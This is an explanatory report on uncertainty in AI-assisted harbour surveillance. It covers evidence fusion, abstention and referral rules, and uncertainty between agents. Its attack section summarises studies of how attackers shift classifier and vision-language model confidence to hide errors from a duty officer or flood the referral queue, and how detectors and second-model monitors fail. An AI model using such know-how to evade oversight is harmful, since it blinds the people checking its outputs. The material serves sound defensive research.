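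No published trial seems to have tested covariance intersection, the conservative rule for unknown correlation, on language models' text answers. The closest test, in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), used a simpler rule, "count each source once". Models received six reports about a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. A source's three reports ranged from independent to identical, and the prompt described how strongly they depended on one another. The researchers could therefore calculate the correct probability. When a source's three reports agreed, they were worth three independent reports if they were independent, one if they were identical, and 1.7 or 1.3 at the two levels in between.

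The rule helped or harmed depending on the model and the dependence:

- Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly without the rule. With it, they discarded useful evidence when the reports were independent, and their average squared error in the probability rose by 0.044.
- Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three identical reports as if they were worth 2.9. The rule reduced its error by 0.030 when the reports were copies and increased it by the same amount when they were independent.
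- GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 of 744 cases with independent reports, yet its answers improved slightly.

The strong models' success relied on the prompt stating that the sources were dependent. A harbour model that reads three port notices would rarely have that information.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, tested what happens when software treats estimates from a shared source as independent. A small language model estimated revenue from invented company memos, and software combined the estimates. With one estimate, the 95% interval contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, it did so only 26% of the time. Bara's figures imply that the 32 estimates carried about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, because they shared the memo's own error and most of the model's misreadings. A formula that accounted for both kinds of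 shared error, using values measured on separate memos, restored the rate to 94–95%.

The software had to be told which estimates came from which memo, because comparing the wording of the reports didn't reveal this. Using four real sources instead of one changed the number of apparent sources by only 0.04, while a change in writing style changed it by 1.4.

### Which fusion tools transfer

**Inverse-variance weighting** needs correct variances and independent errors. Developers can correct a network's variances with labelled data. They can reasonably assume that the camera network's errors are independent of the radar's, though heavy rain can degrade both. Errors are not independent between frames from one camera or between networks trained on similar data. If developers can measure the correlation, the GUM's formula for correlated errors gives the right variance for the result.

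The Kalman filter also assumes that errors don't carry over from one reading to the next. If another sensor, such as the radar, measures the same position, engineers can treat the lasting part of a network's error as an unknown offset and add it to the quantities the filter estimates. They can also raise R, the measurement noise variance. With a correlation of 0.49 between the errors in different frames, ten frames need an R about 5.4 times the single-frame variance, and longer series need a larger one. The filter can't use category labels. Bayes' rule can update the probability of each category instead, but it also overcounts repeated errors unless the calculation includes their dependence.

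Innovation tests work for positions from a network because the system can use physics to predict a ship's movement, whatever the sensor. The tests can miss a constant offset, which is a bigger problem with networks if network errors tend to persist. A weaker version of the test works for labels. A ship doesn't change type between frames, so a label that keeps changing indicates a fault, but a label that is consistently wrong will pass.

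NEES transfers best because it needs only the true values and doesn't depend on how the sensor works. The harbour can use its pilot boat to test the camera network, as long as some runs are in fog and darkness. For text, questions with known answers can provide the true values.

**Covariance intersection** can combine numerical outputs whose correlation is unknown. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) uses it to combine the positions that several drones report for the same obstacle. But it requires that no source understates its own error, and most of the trackers that Osterburg and colleagues tested understated theirs. Before combining the sources, the harbour should enlarge each one's covariance until its NEES is acceptable.

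Covariance intersection applied to a single quantity keeps the estimate with the lowest variance, so the nearest equivalent for text may be to use the best model alone. In Kohli's test and the Colombian law test, the best model did about as well as the vote or better, but finding the best model takes labelled questions.

The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm assumes that fewer than a third of the sources are faulty. Shared errors can break this assumption. For example, all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. The harbour could count all models that use the same photograph as one source, but that would leave only three sources (the photograph, radar and AIS), and the algorithm needs at least four to tolerate a single fault.

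## Attacks that change a model's confidence

An attacker who can alter a model's input can often change the model's confidence without changing its answer. The attacker can raise the confidence to hide errors from the overseer, or lower it to send the overseer many cases that need no attention. Both attacks work well on unprotected image models. The defences tested so far reduce the effect, but they often make the model's confidence less useful. Evidence that the attacker can't alter is a more reliable sign of manipulation than the model's confidence.

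### Same label, different confidence

A classifier's label depends only on which category has the highest probability. With five categories, the label can be "fishing vessel" at any probability from just above 0.20 to 1, so the confidence can change a lot while the label stays the same. Ordinary adversarial attacks add a faint pattern to an image to make the classifier choose a wrong label. A confidence attack uses a similar pattern to change the confidence but keeps the label, so staff who monitor only accuracy won't notice it.

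Suppose the harbour's software accepts labels with at least 80% confidence and refers the rest to the duty officer. The classifier has wrongly labelled a smuggler's boat "fishing vessel" with 55% confidence. An overconfidence attack that raises this to 95% would stop the software from referring the photograph to the officer. An underconfidence attack could push hundreds of correct labels below 80%, so that the smuggler's boat is one referral among many. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, give the example of a hospital that runs unnecessary tests because an attacker has raised the uncertainty attached to patients' data, and the attacker doesn't need to know which diagnoses are right.

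### Four calibration attacks

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four types:

- **Underconfidence attacks** lower the confidence of every answer.
- **Overconfidence attacks** raise it.
- **Maximum miscalibration attacks** lower the confidence of right answers and raise that of wrong ones.
- **Random confidence attacks** move each answer's confidence towards a random value. The scores look plausible but mean very little.

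The targets were two common kinds of image classifier, ResNet and Vision Transformer, on small photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100), pictures of objects (Caltech-101) and German traffic signs. In the main tests the attacker could only submit images and read the scores. ResNet's accuracy stayed at 88% on the small photographs and 97% on the traffic signs, but its calibration collapsed under three of the four attacks:

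| Attack | Average confidence, photographs | ECE, photographs | Average confidence, signs | ECE, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Underconfidence | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.03 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Random confidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Under the overconfidence attack, the model's average confidence on traffic signs was 99.8%, and 97% of its labels were right. The average could be that high only if the wrong labels also had an average confidence of about 90% or more. The attack looks almost harmless when average confidence is compared with accuracy, but an officer who checks low-confidence labels would miss most of the wrong ones.

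An attacker who changes a model's confidence but not its answers can raise the expected calibration error (ECE) to at most 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of categories. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence has a gap of 1 between confidence and accuracy. A right answer needs a confidence of at least 1/K to remain the model's top choice, so its gap is at most 1 − 1/K. For a harbour classifier with five categories and 90% accuracy, the limit is 0.82.

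Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. For traffic signs that ResNet labelled with about 90% confidence, a drop of ten points took 12 queries on average and a rise of ten points took 98. Part of this difference arises because confidence can't exceed 100%. Starting from 80% confidence, the averages were 9 queries for the drop and 19 for the rise.

### Defences that adjust the scores

Obadinma and colleagues tested several defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. Temperature scaling gave almost no protection, with an ECE of 0.64 on the small photographs after the attack. Training ResNet on calibration attacks reduced the ECE only to 0.50. Their own method, compression scaling, worked best overall. It moves low confidence scores into a narrower, higher range, and it reduced the ECE to 0.22 on the photographs and 0.10 on the traffic signs.

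Compression scaling works because it assumes that an accurate classifier should have high confidence. On a dark night, when most labels are wrong, it would raise the confidence of wrong labels. It also appears to keep the scores in their original order, so if an attack has ranked wrong labels above right ones, the officer would still check the wrong photographs.

### Training on altered images

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for attacks that try to change the label it assigns. During training, software searches for the small change to each image that is most likely to cause a wrong label, and the classifier learns to label the altered image correctly. Ledda and colleagues asked whether this training also protects the classifier's confidence from attack.

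For two categories, they derive how adversarial training changes the ideal confidence. If the true probability of a category is z and an attacker can move the classifier's probability by β, training settles at

α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z at 0.9 and β at 0.2, the classifier reports 0.74 instead of 0.9. An overconfidence attack then raises the report to 0.94, which is close to the true value of 0.9. The defense works by making the classifier underconfident before any attack. The derivation assumes that training reaches a perfect balance between classifier and attacker, which real training may not achieve.

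Tests on 23 publicly available models broadly fit this explanation. After an overconfidence attack, only five of the 15 models for small photographs and four of the eight for larger ones (ImageNet) were overconfident on average. But one model's confidence was 39 percentage points below its 86% accuracy before any attack. With the harbour's 80% threshold, such a model would probably refer most photographs to the officer, which is the goal of an underconfidence attack.

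The models were less well protected when the images showed unfamiliar things. Ledda and colleagues added images from categories that six of the models had never seen, altered to look familiar. The AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 for five models and to 0.35 for the sixth.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar trade-off. By changing each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, they raised an ordinary ImageNet classifier's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%. An adversarially trained version's error rose from 9.0% to 13.5%. Ledda and colleagues conclude that confidence needs no defence beyond adversarial training. Obadinma and colleagues consider the robust models they tested unsuitable where calibration matters, because their ECE was already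 0.14–0.19 before the attack. These findings are compatible because adversarial training makes confidence harder to change but doesn't make it correct.

### Attacks on newer kinds of model

Later studies extended the attacks to other models. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) attacked a small network that represents its weights as probability distributions, a design meant to give better uncertainty estimates. After small changes to the images, the network's uncertainty no longer separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) covers networks that classify items partly by their links to other items.

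The attacker can also be the model's owner. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that an institution can train a model to be underconfident about chosen groups of cases while its overall accuracy stays high. The institution could then turn people away and claim it was being cautious. The paper proposes a cryptographic audit that lets outsiders verify the calibration error without seeing the model. The audit works only if its test data include the affected cases.

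Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked four vision-language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels and rejected any alteration that changed even one character of the answer. They tested seven measures of confidence on three sets of questions, including token probabilities and probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The median AUROC was 0.72–0.83 on clean images and at most 0.09 on attacked ones, which means that wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than right ones after the attack.

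That attacker knew which answers were right. An attacker without this knowledge can assume that confident answers are right, then lower the confidence of those answers and raise the confidence of the rest. This reduced the AUROC to 0.26–0.46 for the two measures tested, which is still worse than guessing.

An attack that changes a model's confidence can make a referral rule harmful. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. In the worst case, the attack made the rule accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. When they aimed the attack at the rule itself, the accepted answers were less accurate than if the system had accepted every answer. This happened in all 12 combinations of model and question set.

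These attacks needed access to the model's internal calculations and control of the image file, and they didn't transfer to other models. Someone who could alter the harbour's camera feed might manage such an attack if the harbour used a model whose weights anyone can download. Longer answers, of tens of words, gave some protection. The trained probes then kept an AUROC of about 0.6 on two of the four models, but token probability still failed on all four.

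### Certified calibration

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every alteration up to a given size, including attacks that nobody has tried. Emde and colleagues base theirs on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image (100,000 in most of their tests), classifies each copy and combines the results. A small alteration hardly changes the combined result because it is small compared with the noise. The method then calculates a radius within which the label can't change, and lower and upper limits, l and u, for the confidence.

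The worst possible Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, follows directly. The attacker does the most damage by moving every right answer to its lower limit and every wrong answer to its upper limit:

worst score = [Σ (1 − l)² over right answers + Σ u² over wrong answers] ÷ number of answers

Suppose nine correct labels each have confidence limits of 0.80 and 0.95, and one wrong label has limits of 0.50 and 0.70. The worst score is (9 × 0.04 + 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.085.

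The worst ECE is harder to find, because changing an answer's confidence can move it to another bin. Emde and colleagues search for it numerically. Since a search can miss the worst case, the result is an estimate of the limit and not a strict guarantee. For small photographs in ten categories, they report these values:

| Radius | Images with a certified correct label | Worst ECE found, adversarial training | Worst ECE found, training on calibration attacks |
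|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The radius is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. On these small images, a radius of 1.00 allows every colour value to change by about 4.6 of 255 levels. The common test attack changes each value by up to 8 levels, which is up to 1.74 when measured the same way, so even the last row doesn't cover it.

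Real attacks may do much less damage than these limits allow, but a limit of 47% would do little to reassure a harbour authority. The limits also apply only to images whose label the method could certify, and only to small changes in those images, so they don't cover a swapped photograph or a false AIS position.

### Altered text and stated confidence

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tried to lower the confidence that language models state in their answers. They mainly tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller tests on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. All four models are now several generations old.

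Among attacks that changed the question, one that replaced, swapped or removed words lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions, by about 18 points where it worked. It also changed 42% of the answers that had been right and 74% of those that had been wrong. Other attacks added a string of words to the model's standing instructions, where it would affect every later question. The largest average drop from these attacks was 29.5 points, for Llama 3 8B on one set of questions. The same kind of attack lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by only 1.6 points on average.

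The cases where confidence changed little are more worrying for an overseer. Alterations designed to cause wrong answers reduced accuracy, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%. Obadinma and Zhu also deleted each question's words one by one, starting with the most important. The answers changed much more readily than the confidence did, and average confidence changed by less than 15% even with most of the question gone.

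Confidence shifted a lot when the prompt contained a phrase telling the model to be more or less confident. A sentence hidden in a port notice might have the same effect, but the study didn't test planted documents. In the *NOVA* tests, stated confidence stayed about the same when passages supported a wrong answer. Obadinma and Zhu didn't test attacks that raise confidence either, and they expect such attacks to have less room to raise it because the models are already so confident.

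Common defences did little to stop the attacks. Rewording the prompt before the model reads it changed the model's confidence on harmless prompts too, and filters for unnatural text missed most of the attacks.

### Can confidence reveal manipulation?

Tampering with a model's input does not necessarily lower the model's confidence, because the model computes that confidence from the altered input, without access to the original. If a forged AIS message is identical to the one a tanker at that anchorage would send, the model has to treat the two messages alike.

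A pattern hidden in an image leaves traces that software could find, so one option is to train a separate detector on attacked images. Obadinma and colleagues tested three existing detectors. On traffic signs, the AUROC of one fell from 0.99 for attacks on the label to 0.83 for underconfidence attacks and 0.50 for overconfidence attacks. But the same detector's AUROC stayed at 0.95 or higher when the attacker used the classifier's internal calculations to make the pattern.

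None of those attackers was trying to avoid the detector. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) warns that a detector that looks convincing against fixed attacks often fails once the attacker knows about the detector. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained probes to resist their attack. For one model, a lightly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on clean images and 0.06 under attack. Stronger training raised the AUROC under attack to 0.39 but lowered it on clean images to 0.63. They didn't try retraining the whole model, which might work better.

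Randomised smoothing has a firmer basis, since its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the method. But in limited tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, smoothing seemed to withstand attacks that ignored it and failed against attacks designed to overcome it. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers only changes up to a certain length. A change of 8 levels throughout a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has a length of about 12, four times the largest radius that Emde and colleagues tested.

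The remaining option is a second source. Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave the image, question and answer to another vision-language model and asked it whether the answer was right. How well this worked depended on the attacker's access to the second model:

| Attacker's access to the second model | Average AUROC of its judgements |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.66 |
| None (attack aimed at the first model) | 0.57 |
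| Can see whether it accepts an answer | 0.60 |
| Can see its confidence scores | 0.48 |
| Can see its internal calculations | 0.29 |

The second model helps while the attacker can't access it, so the harbour should keep that model's scores private. But it receives the same altered image as the first model, and its judgements weren't very good even without an attack.

A separate sensor avoids this problem, just as timing a ship's radio signal provides a check on a spoofed position. A pattern in the camera image can raise the classifier's confidence in "fishing vessel" to 99%, but it can't change the radar echo. If radar shows the vessel moving at 35 knots, the officer has a reason to doubt the label, however high the classifier's confidence is. An attacker would then have to fool the radar as well, which is harder but possible, as the test with a real buoy and false AIS messages showed.

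## When to withhold an answer and refer the case to a person

A system can withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong and refer the case to a person. The basic rule is to weigh the chance of an error against the burden of a referral. This works well when the system's confidence is calibrated and the person has time to review the referred cases. Bad inputs can undermine both conditions at once by making confidence less reliable and increasing the number of referrals.

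### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, derived the rule in 1957 and developed it further in 1970. If an error costs E and a referral costs R, accepting an answer that has probability p of being wrong costs p × E on average. Referral is cheaper when

p > R ÷ E

Suppose the duty officer's check of a photograph costs the harbour £20, and acting on a wrong label costs £400 on average. R ÷ E is then 0.05, so the software should refer every label with a confidence below 95%. Accepting a label with 88% confidence has an expected cost of £48, which is more than the £20 cost of a check.

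The rule requires the true probability of an error. If the classifier labels black frames with a confidence of 0.97 but gets 70% of them wrong, the software calculates an expected loss of £12 for accepting such a label, when the real expected loss is £280. The rule also assumes that the officer always gets the right answer and that the hundredth referral of the night costs no more than the first.

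### The accuracy–coverage curve

In selective prediction, a system answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold and otherwise withholds the answer. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself. As the threshold rises, coverage falls, and accuracy on the remaining answers should improve. Developers often don't know how to weigh wrong answers against referrals, so they compare the results at every possible threshold by plotting accuracy against coverage, which gives the accuracy–coverage curve.

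For example, the classifier might label ten photographs and get eight right. Sorted from the most to the least confident, the fifth and ninth labels are wrong:

| Coverage | Accuracy of accepted labels | Best possible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 80% | 100% | 20 points |
| 80% | 87.5% | 100% | 12.5 points |
| 90% | 78% | 89% | 11 points |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The "best possible" column assumes a perfect ranking, in which every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this upper bound as their benchmark. If a is the accuracy on all cases and c is the coverage, then

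best accuracy = 1 if c ≤ a, and a ÷ c if c > a

They show that five things can contribute to the gap between a real system and this bound:

- Ambiguous inputs, which they call Bayes noise. Some photographs don't show enough to tell a tug from a trawler, so even an ideal classifier has to guess.
- Approximation error, which arises when the classifier is too simple for the task.
- Ranking error, when wrong answers have higher confidence than right ones.
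- Statistical noise from a limited number of test cases. Four times as many cases halve it.
- Other practical problems, mainly incomplete training and shift.

The five parts add up to an upper limit on the gap. They overlap, since a stronger model often reduces several of them together, so engineers can't always tell which one is responsible.

Ambiguous questions can widen the gap a great deal. In a small test on exam questions, Rabanser and Papernot measured the average gap over all coverage levels for two sizes of Gemma 3, an open language model. The gap was 0.107 with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 with 12 billion. For the smaller model, though, it was only 0.018 on the clearest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the quarter where people and language models agreed least. A better confidence score can help the system withhold answers to ambiguous questions, but it can't make those questions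 answerable.

### Why recalibration barely changes which cases get referred

On yes-or-no questions, temperature scaling can't change how the answers rank by confidence. So if the officer has time to check the 20 lowest-confidence labels of tonight's 200, the software refers the same 20 with or without scaling.

With three or more categories, changing the temperature can, in rare cases, reverse which of two answers has the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example that could come from two photographs. In the first, one category leads and the other two are tied one point behind. In the second, two categories are almost level and the third is far behind. At a temperature of 1, the confidence is 0.576 for the first photograph and 0.512 for the second. At a temperature of 3, it is 0.411 for the first and 0.428 for the second. Such a reversal requires particular differences in the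 scores of the losing categories.

Temperature scaling does matter if the harbour uses a fixed threshold such as 95%, because it changes how many labels pass and therefore how many cases the officer receives. The ranking determines which cases those are. Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for instance, gives every answer in a bin the same confidence, so the software can only choose among them at random.

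To improve the ranking, developers need a score that contains new information. Ensembles of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most in Rabanser and Papernot's image tests, while temperature scaling left it almost unchanged. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes a method that needs less computation because it compares copies of a single network saved during training. If the label for a photograph kept changing between copies, the final label is less trustworthy.

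### Thresholds set on clean inputs

A threshold chosen on good data can let through many more errors when the data get worse. Suppose that on clear nights 900 of 1,000 labels pass the harbour's threshold and 18 of those are wrong. In fog, confidence falls somewhat and only 700 pass, but 140 of those are wrong. The officer now receives nearly eight times as many wrong labels without a warning, even though the system appears more cautious because referrals have tripled.

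Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap widened as they corrupted small photographs more severely, and that it was also larger on tissue slides from a different hospital. Lehmann and colleagues report that the average gap for satellite images rose from 0.038 on clean data to 0.187 on shifted data. They conclude that referral can't catch these errors because the models make them confidently. The smaller vision-language model in the low-light tests had a milder version of this problem.

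The threshold held up better in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, which removed evidence instead of corrupting it. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with 15–18 frames from each video and then with only six. The software accepted answers with a stated confidence above about 0.7:

| Type of question | Answered, all frames | Answered, six frames | Wrong, all frames | Wrong, six frames |
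|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.7% | 53.7% | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Causes | 57% | 40% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Order of events | 53% | 40% | 17.0% | 7.5% |
| Descriptions | 81% | 81% | 7.4% | 13.6% |

The overall error rate stayed the same because the system withheld more answers. On descriptive questions it withheld no more than before, and the error rate nearly doubled, from six wrong answers to eleven. This rise could partly be chance, but it shows why the harbour should check a threshold separately for each kind of case.

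The paper seems too strict in calling the model overconfident because its median confidence stayed at 0.9 when it saw only a third of the frames. The missing frames can't have mattered much, since accuracy on all questions fell only from 76.4% to 72.6%. Average stated confidence fell by a similar amount, from 0.82 to 0.79. The model's internal confidence is a clearer failure. When the model saw only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell by five percentage points, but its average internal confidence fell by only one.

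### A method that refuses to extrapolate

Some methods can withhold an answer when they have too little relevant data, however confident the model is. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares one such method with 11 that always answer. Each method had to give a range that contained the true value 95% of the time. The seven datasets included concrete strength, power-plant output and wear in a ship's gas turbine.

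When the test cases resembled the training cases, the conformal methods (which set their ranges from errors on held-out examples) were right at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. The researchers then tested the methods on conditions outside the training data, for example by using data from ships at up to 21 knots to make predictions for 24–27 knots. In these tests, the 11 methods that always answered were right only 40–75% of the time on average. Tuning them on the original data didn't reliably help.

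The twelfth method is conformal prediction with reweighted examples, except that it also counts the new case's weight in the total and treats that case's unknown error as infinite. If 99 old examples and the new case each have a weight of 1, the new case has 1% of the total, and the method can give a finite 95% range. If the new case has a weight of 10 because few old examples resemble it, its share rises to 10 ÷ 109, or about 9%. The old examples then make up only about 91% of the total, which is less than the 95% required, so the range is infinite and the method withholds its answer.

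Under severe shift, this method withheld 85% of its answers on average, and 98% where the new conditions lay completely outside the old ones. Most of the answers it gave were about as reliable as claimed, but on the concrete data it answered only about eight cases per run and was right on 67% of them.

The method can also withhold too much when the shift is mild. What matters is the effective sample size:

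effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of each held-out example. If ten of 100 examples have a weight of 9 and the rest have a weight of 1, they are worth only 36 equally weighted examples. Under mild shift, the method withheld 76% of its answers on a dataset with an effective size of 7, and at most 1% where the size was above 120. Giving it the exact weights instead of estimated ones didn't reduce this. A harbour that wants fewer referrals on dark nights therefore needs more labelled photographs from dark nights.

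This method can miss inputs that look familiar but mean something different. Lawal and colleagues include a low-cost air sensor that developers calibrated before December and then left running through the winter. The readings stayed almost entirely within their old range, but their relationship to the pollution had changed. The method still answered 32% of the winter cases. It was right on 95% of those, although nothing guaranteed that accuracy. A spoofed AIS position can be just as hard to recognise.

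### How often leading models guess

Language models can also decline to answer on their own. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions on many topics and measures each model's hallucination rate. This is the share of questions answered wrongly, rather than declined, among those the model fails to answer correctly.

| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
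| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The figures for the two GPT models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Models this capable can differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer.

A model that guesses often can still be accurate. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same test. Suppose one model can answer 60% of the questions and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another can answer 50% and guesses on 4% of the rest. The first gives wrong answers to about 24% of all questions and the second to 2%. By Chow's reasoning, the first is the better choice only if a referral is more than about two-thirds as bad as an error, which is unlikely in a harbour.

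These questions test recall of facts, so the rates may not apply to black frames or contradictory reports. A harbour should run a similar test with inputs that don't contain the answer.

### When an adversary supplies some of the inputs

A smuggler might feed the system strange inputs to cause errors. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study what a system can guarantee in that situation if it may withhold answers. Cases arrive one at a time, and an adversary can insert as many as it likes. They count wrong answers and answers withheld on genuine cases as mistakes, but not answers withheld on inserted cases.

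Sometimes the system only has to learn a single cutoff, such as the unknown length above which a vessel needs a pilot. For rules this simple, Yu and Blanchard cite an earlier algorithm that keeps the expected number of wrong answers below 2√T over T cases, and the expected number of needless referrals below √T × log T. With 10,000 cases, that is an average of at most 200 wrong answers and about 920 needless referrals, even if the adversary inserted half the cases. They also prove that, whatever method the system uses, some adversary can force an average of at least 3 wrong answers or at least 50 needless referrals over 10,000 cases.

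Their main result covers more complicated rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. A single cutoff has a VC dimension of 1. For a VC dimension of d, their algorithm can keep wrong answers to about T^(3/4) and needless referrals to about d² × (log T)^(5/3) × T^(3/4). Both become a vanishing share of all cases as T grows, but very slowly. If we set the unstated constants to 1 and d to 2, the limit on needless referrals is larger than the total number of cases until T reaches about a trillion. The result shows that learning is possible in principle, but a harbour can't get a useful figure from it.

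The guarantees also rest on strong assumptions:

- Genuine cases are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, so fog that lasts all week would violate this.
- A fixed rule from a known class gives the correct label for every case, without exceptions.
- The system learns the true label afterwards, even for inserted cases. In a variant with similar guarantees, it learns the label only when it has answered.
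- For rules in general, the adversary must choose its inputs in advance. The guarantee covers adversaries that adapt to the system's answers only for certain classes of rules, such as linear classifiers.

In the harbour, the hardest assumption to accept is that withholding an answer on an inserted case has no downside. Each withheld answer takes up the officer's time, which is what an underconfidence attack exploits. The analysis also counts all wrong answers equally, but a single wrong answer on the right night is enough for the smuggler.

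### Referral queues

The value of a referral depends on how soon somebody can deal with it. Suppose the officer takes three minutes per case on average, and could therefore handle 20 an hour. If cases arrive at random and the time each one takes varies randomly, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from referral to decision as

1 ÷ (20 − cases per hour) hours

The decision takes six minutes with 10 cases an hour and half an hour with 18. A boat two miles out at 10 knots reaches the breakwater in 12 minutes, so on a busy night the decision would usually come too late.

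The harbour could respond by handling the most urgent and costly cases first, or by raising the cost of referral in Chow's rule when the queue is long. The second option means accepting more doubtful labels on the nights when they are most likely to be wrong. Lawal and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to handle withheld cases, whether by a cautious default, an extra safety margin, a new measurement or human review. The harbour's default might be to treat an unidentified vessel as suspicious until radar or a radio call shows whether it is.

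### Learning to defer

A person can make mistakes too. If the officer would be wrong with probability h, a referral costs R + h × E, and it is worthwhile only when

p − h > R ÷ E

With the earlier costs, the officer has to be at least five percentage points more accurate than the classifier for a referral to be worthwhile. Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of photographs that show either a yacht or a tug, and the officer mislabels 2%. The difference is eight points, so these cases should go to the officer. On black frames, the classifier might be wrong 70% of the time and the officer 68%. Showing the officer the same black frame would then waste £20, and a searchlight or a second camera would help more.

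In learning to defer, developers train a model on cases and people's decisions about them, so that it refers the cases where a person is likely to do better than the model. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel named the approach in 2018. It requires records of human decisions under the conditions that matter, including poor conditions. These records go out of date when staff change, and an officer with 40 cases waiting may be less accurate than during data collection.

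### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's trial of an AI system in Thai clinics showed that a sensible quality check can burden people. The system examined photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and rejected poor-quality photographs without grading them. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported in 2020 that it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) in its first six months of use.

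Many clinics had no room that they could darken properly, so nurses often had to take photographs in poor light. Under the original protocol, a patient whose photograph the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought they could read. Refusing to grade these images may well have prevented errors, but it burdened patients and nurses. The researchers later changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's records before deciding on a referral.

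In a larger Thai study published in 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found that the system was about 95% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Of 7,651 patients at nine clinics, 31.5% needed a referral because of disease, poor eyesight or an image the system couldn't grade. A clinic that used only the accuracy figure to plan its specialist appointments would have far too few of them.

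## How uncertainty is lost between language-model agents

An agent is a language model that works in several steps and can use tools such as a search engine. When agents work in a chain, each usually passes on its answer without indicating how uncertain it is. The next agent then treats a guess as a fact, and even a well-calibrated confidence estimate at the end covers only the last step. Researchers have built methods that carry uncertainty from step to step. These help when an agent is uncertain, but they don't account for tools that return false data. Agents that detect such data rarely report it.

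### A near-tie becomes one filled-in field

Suppose the harbour divides the language model's work among three agents. The first identifies the vessel, the second looks it up in the port's records, and the third writes the briefing. An AIS message arrives with the first letter of the ship's name missing. Two local boats fit, and the first agent gives the Karin a probability of 51% and the Marin 49%. Its form has only one field for the name, so it enters "Karin". The second agent finds that the Karin is a fishing boat with a clean record. The third writes, "Fishing boat Karin returning to port, no action needed." The Marin is on a customs watch list, but no agent looked it up.

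An agent can pass on an uncertain decision in a form that looks reliable, such as a completed field, a valid database query or a fluent sentence, and later components then trust it too much. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) coined the term "confidence laundering" for this in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*.

The formal argument is that a handoff reduces a probability distribution to a single choice, and that many distributions lead to the same choice. In the paper's example, an agent picks the same search query in two cases. It gives the query a probability of 95% in the first case and 36% in the second, where two rival queries have 34% and 30%. The entropy is 0.23 in the first case and 1.10 in the second, almost the maximum for three options. A later agent that sees only the query has to treat the two cases alike, however good it is at estimating uncertainty. Poor search results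 might still make it suspicious, but it can't learn from them how close the original decision was.

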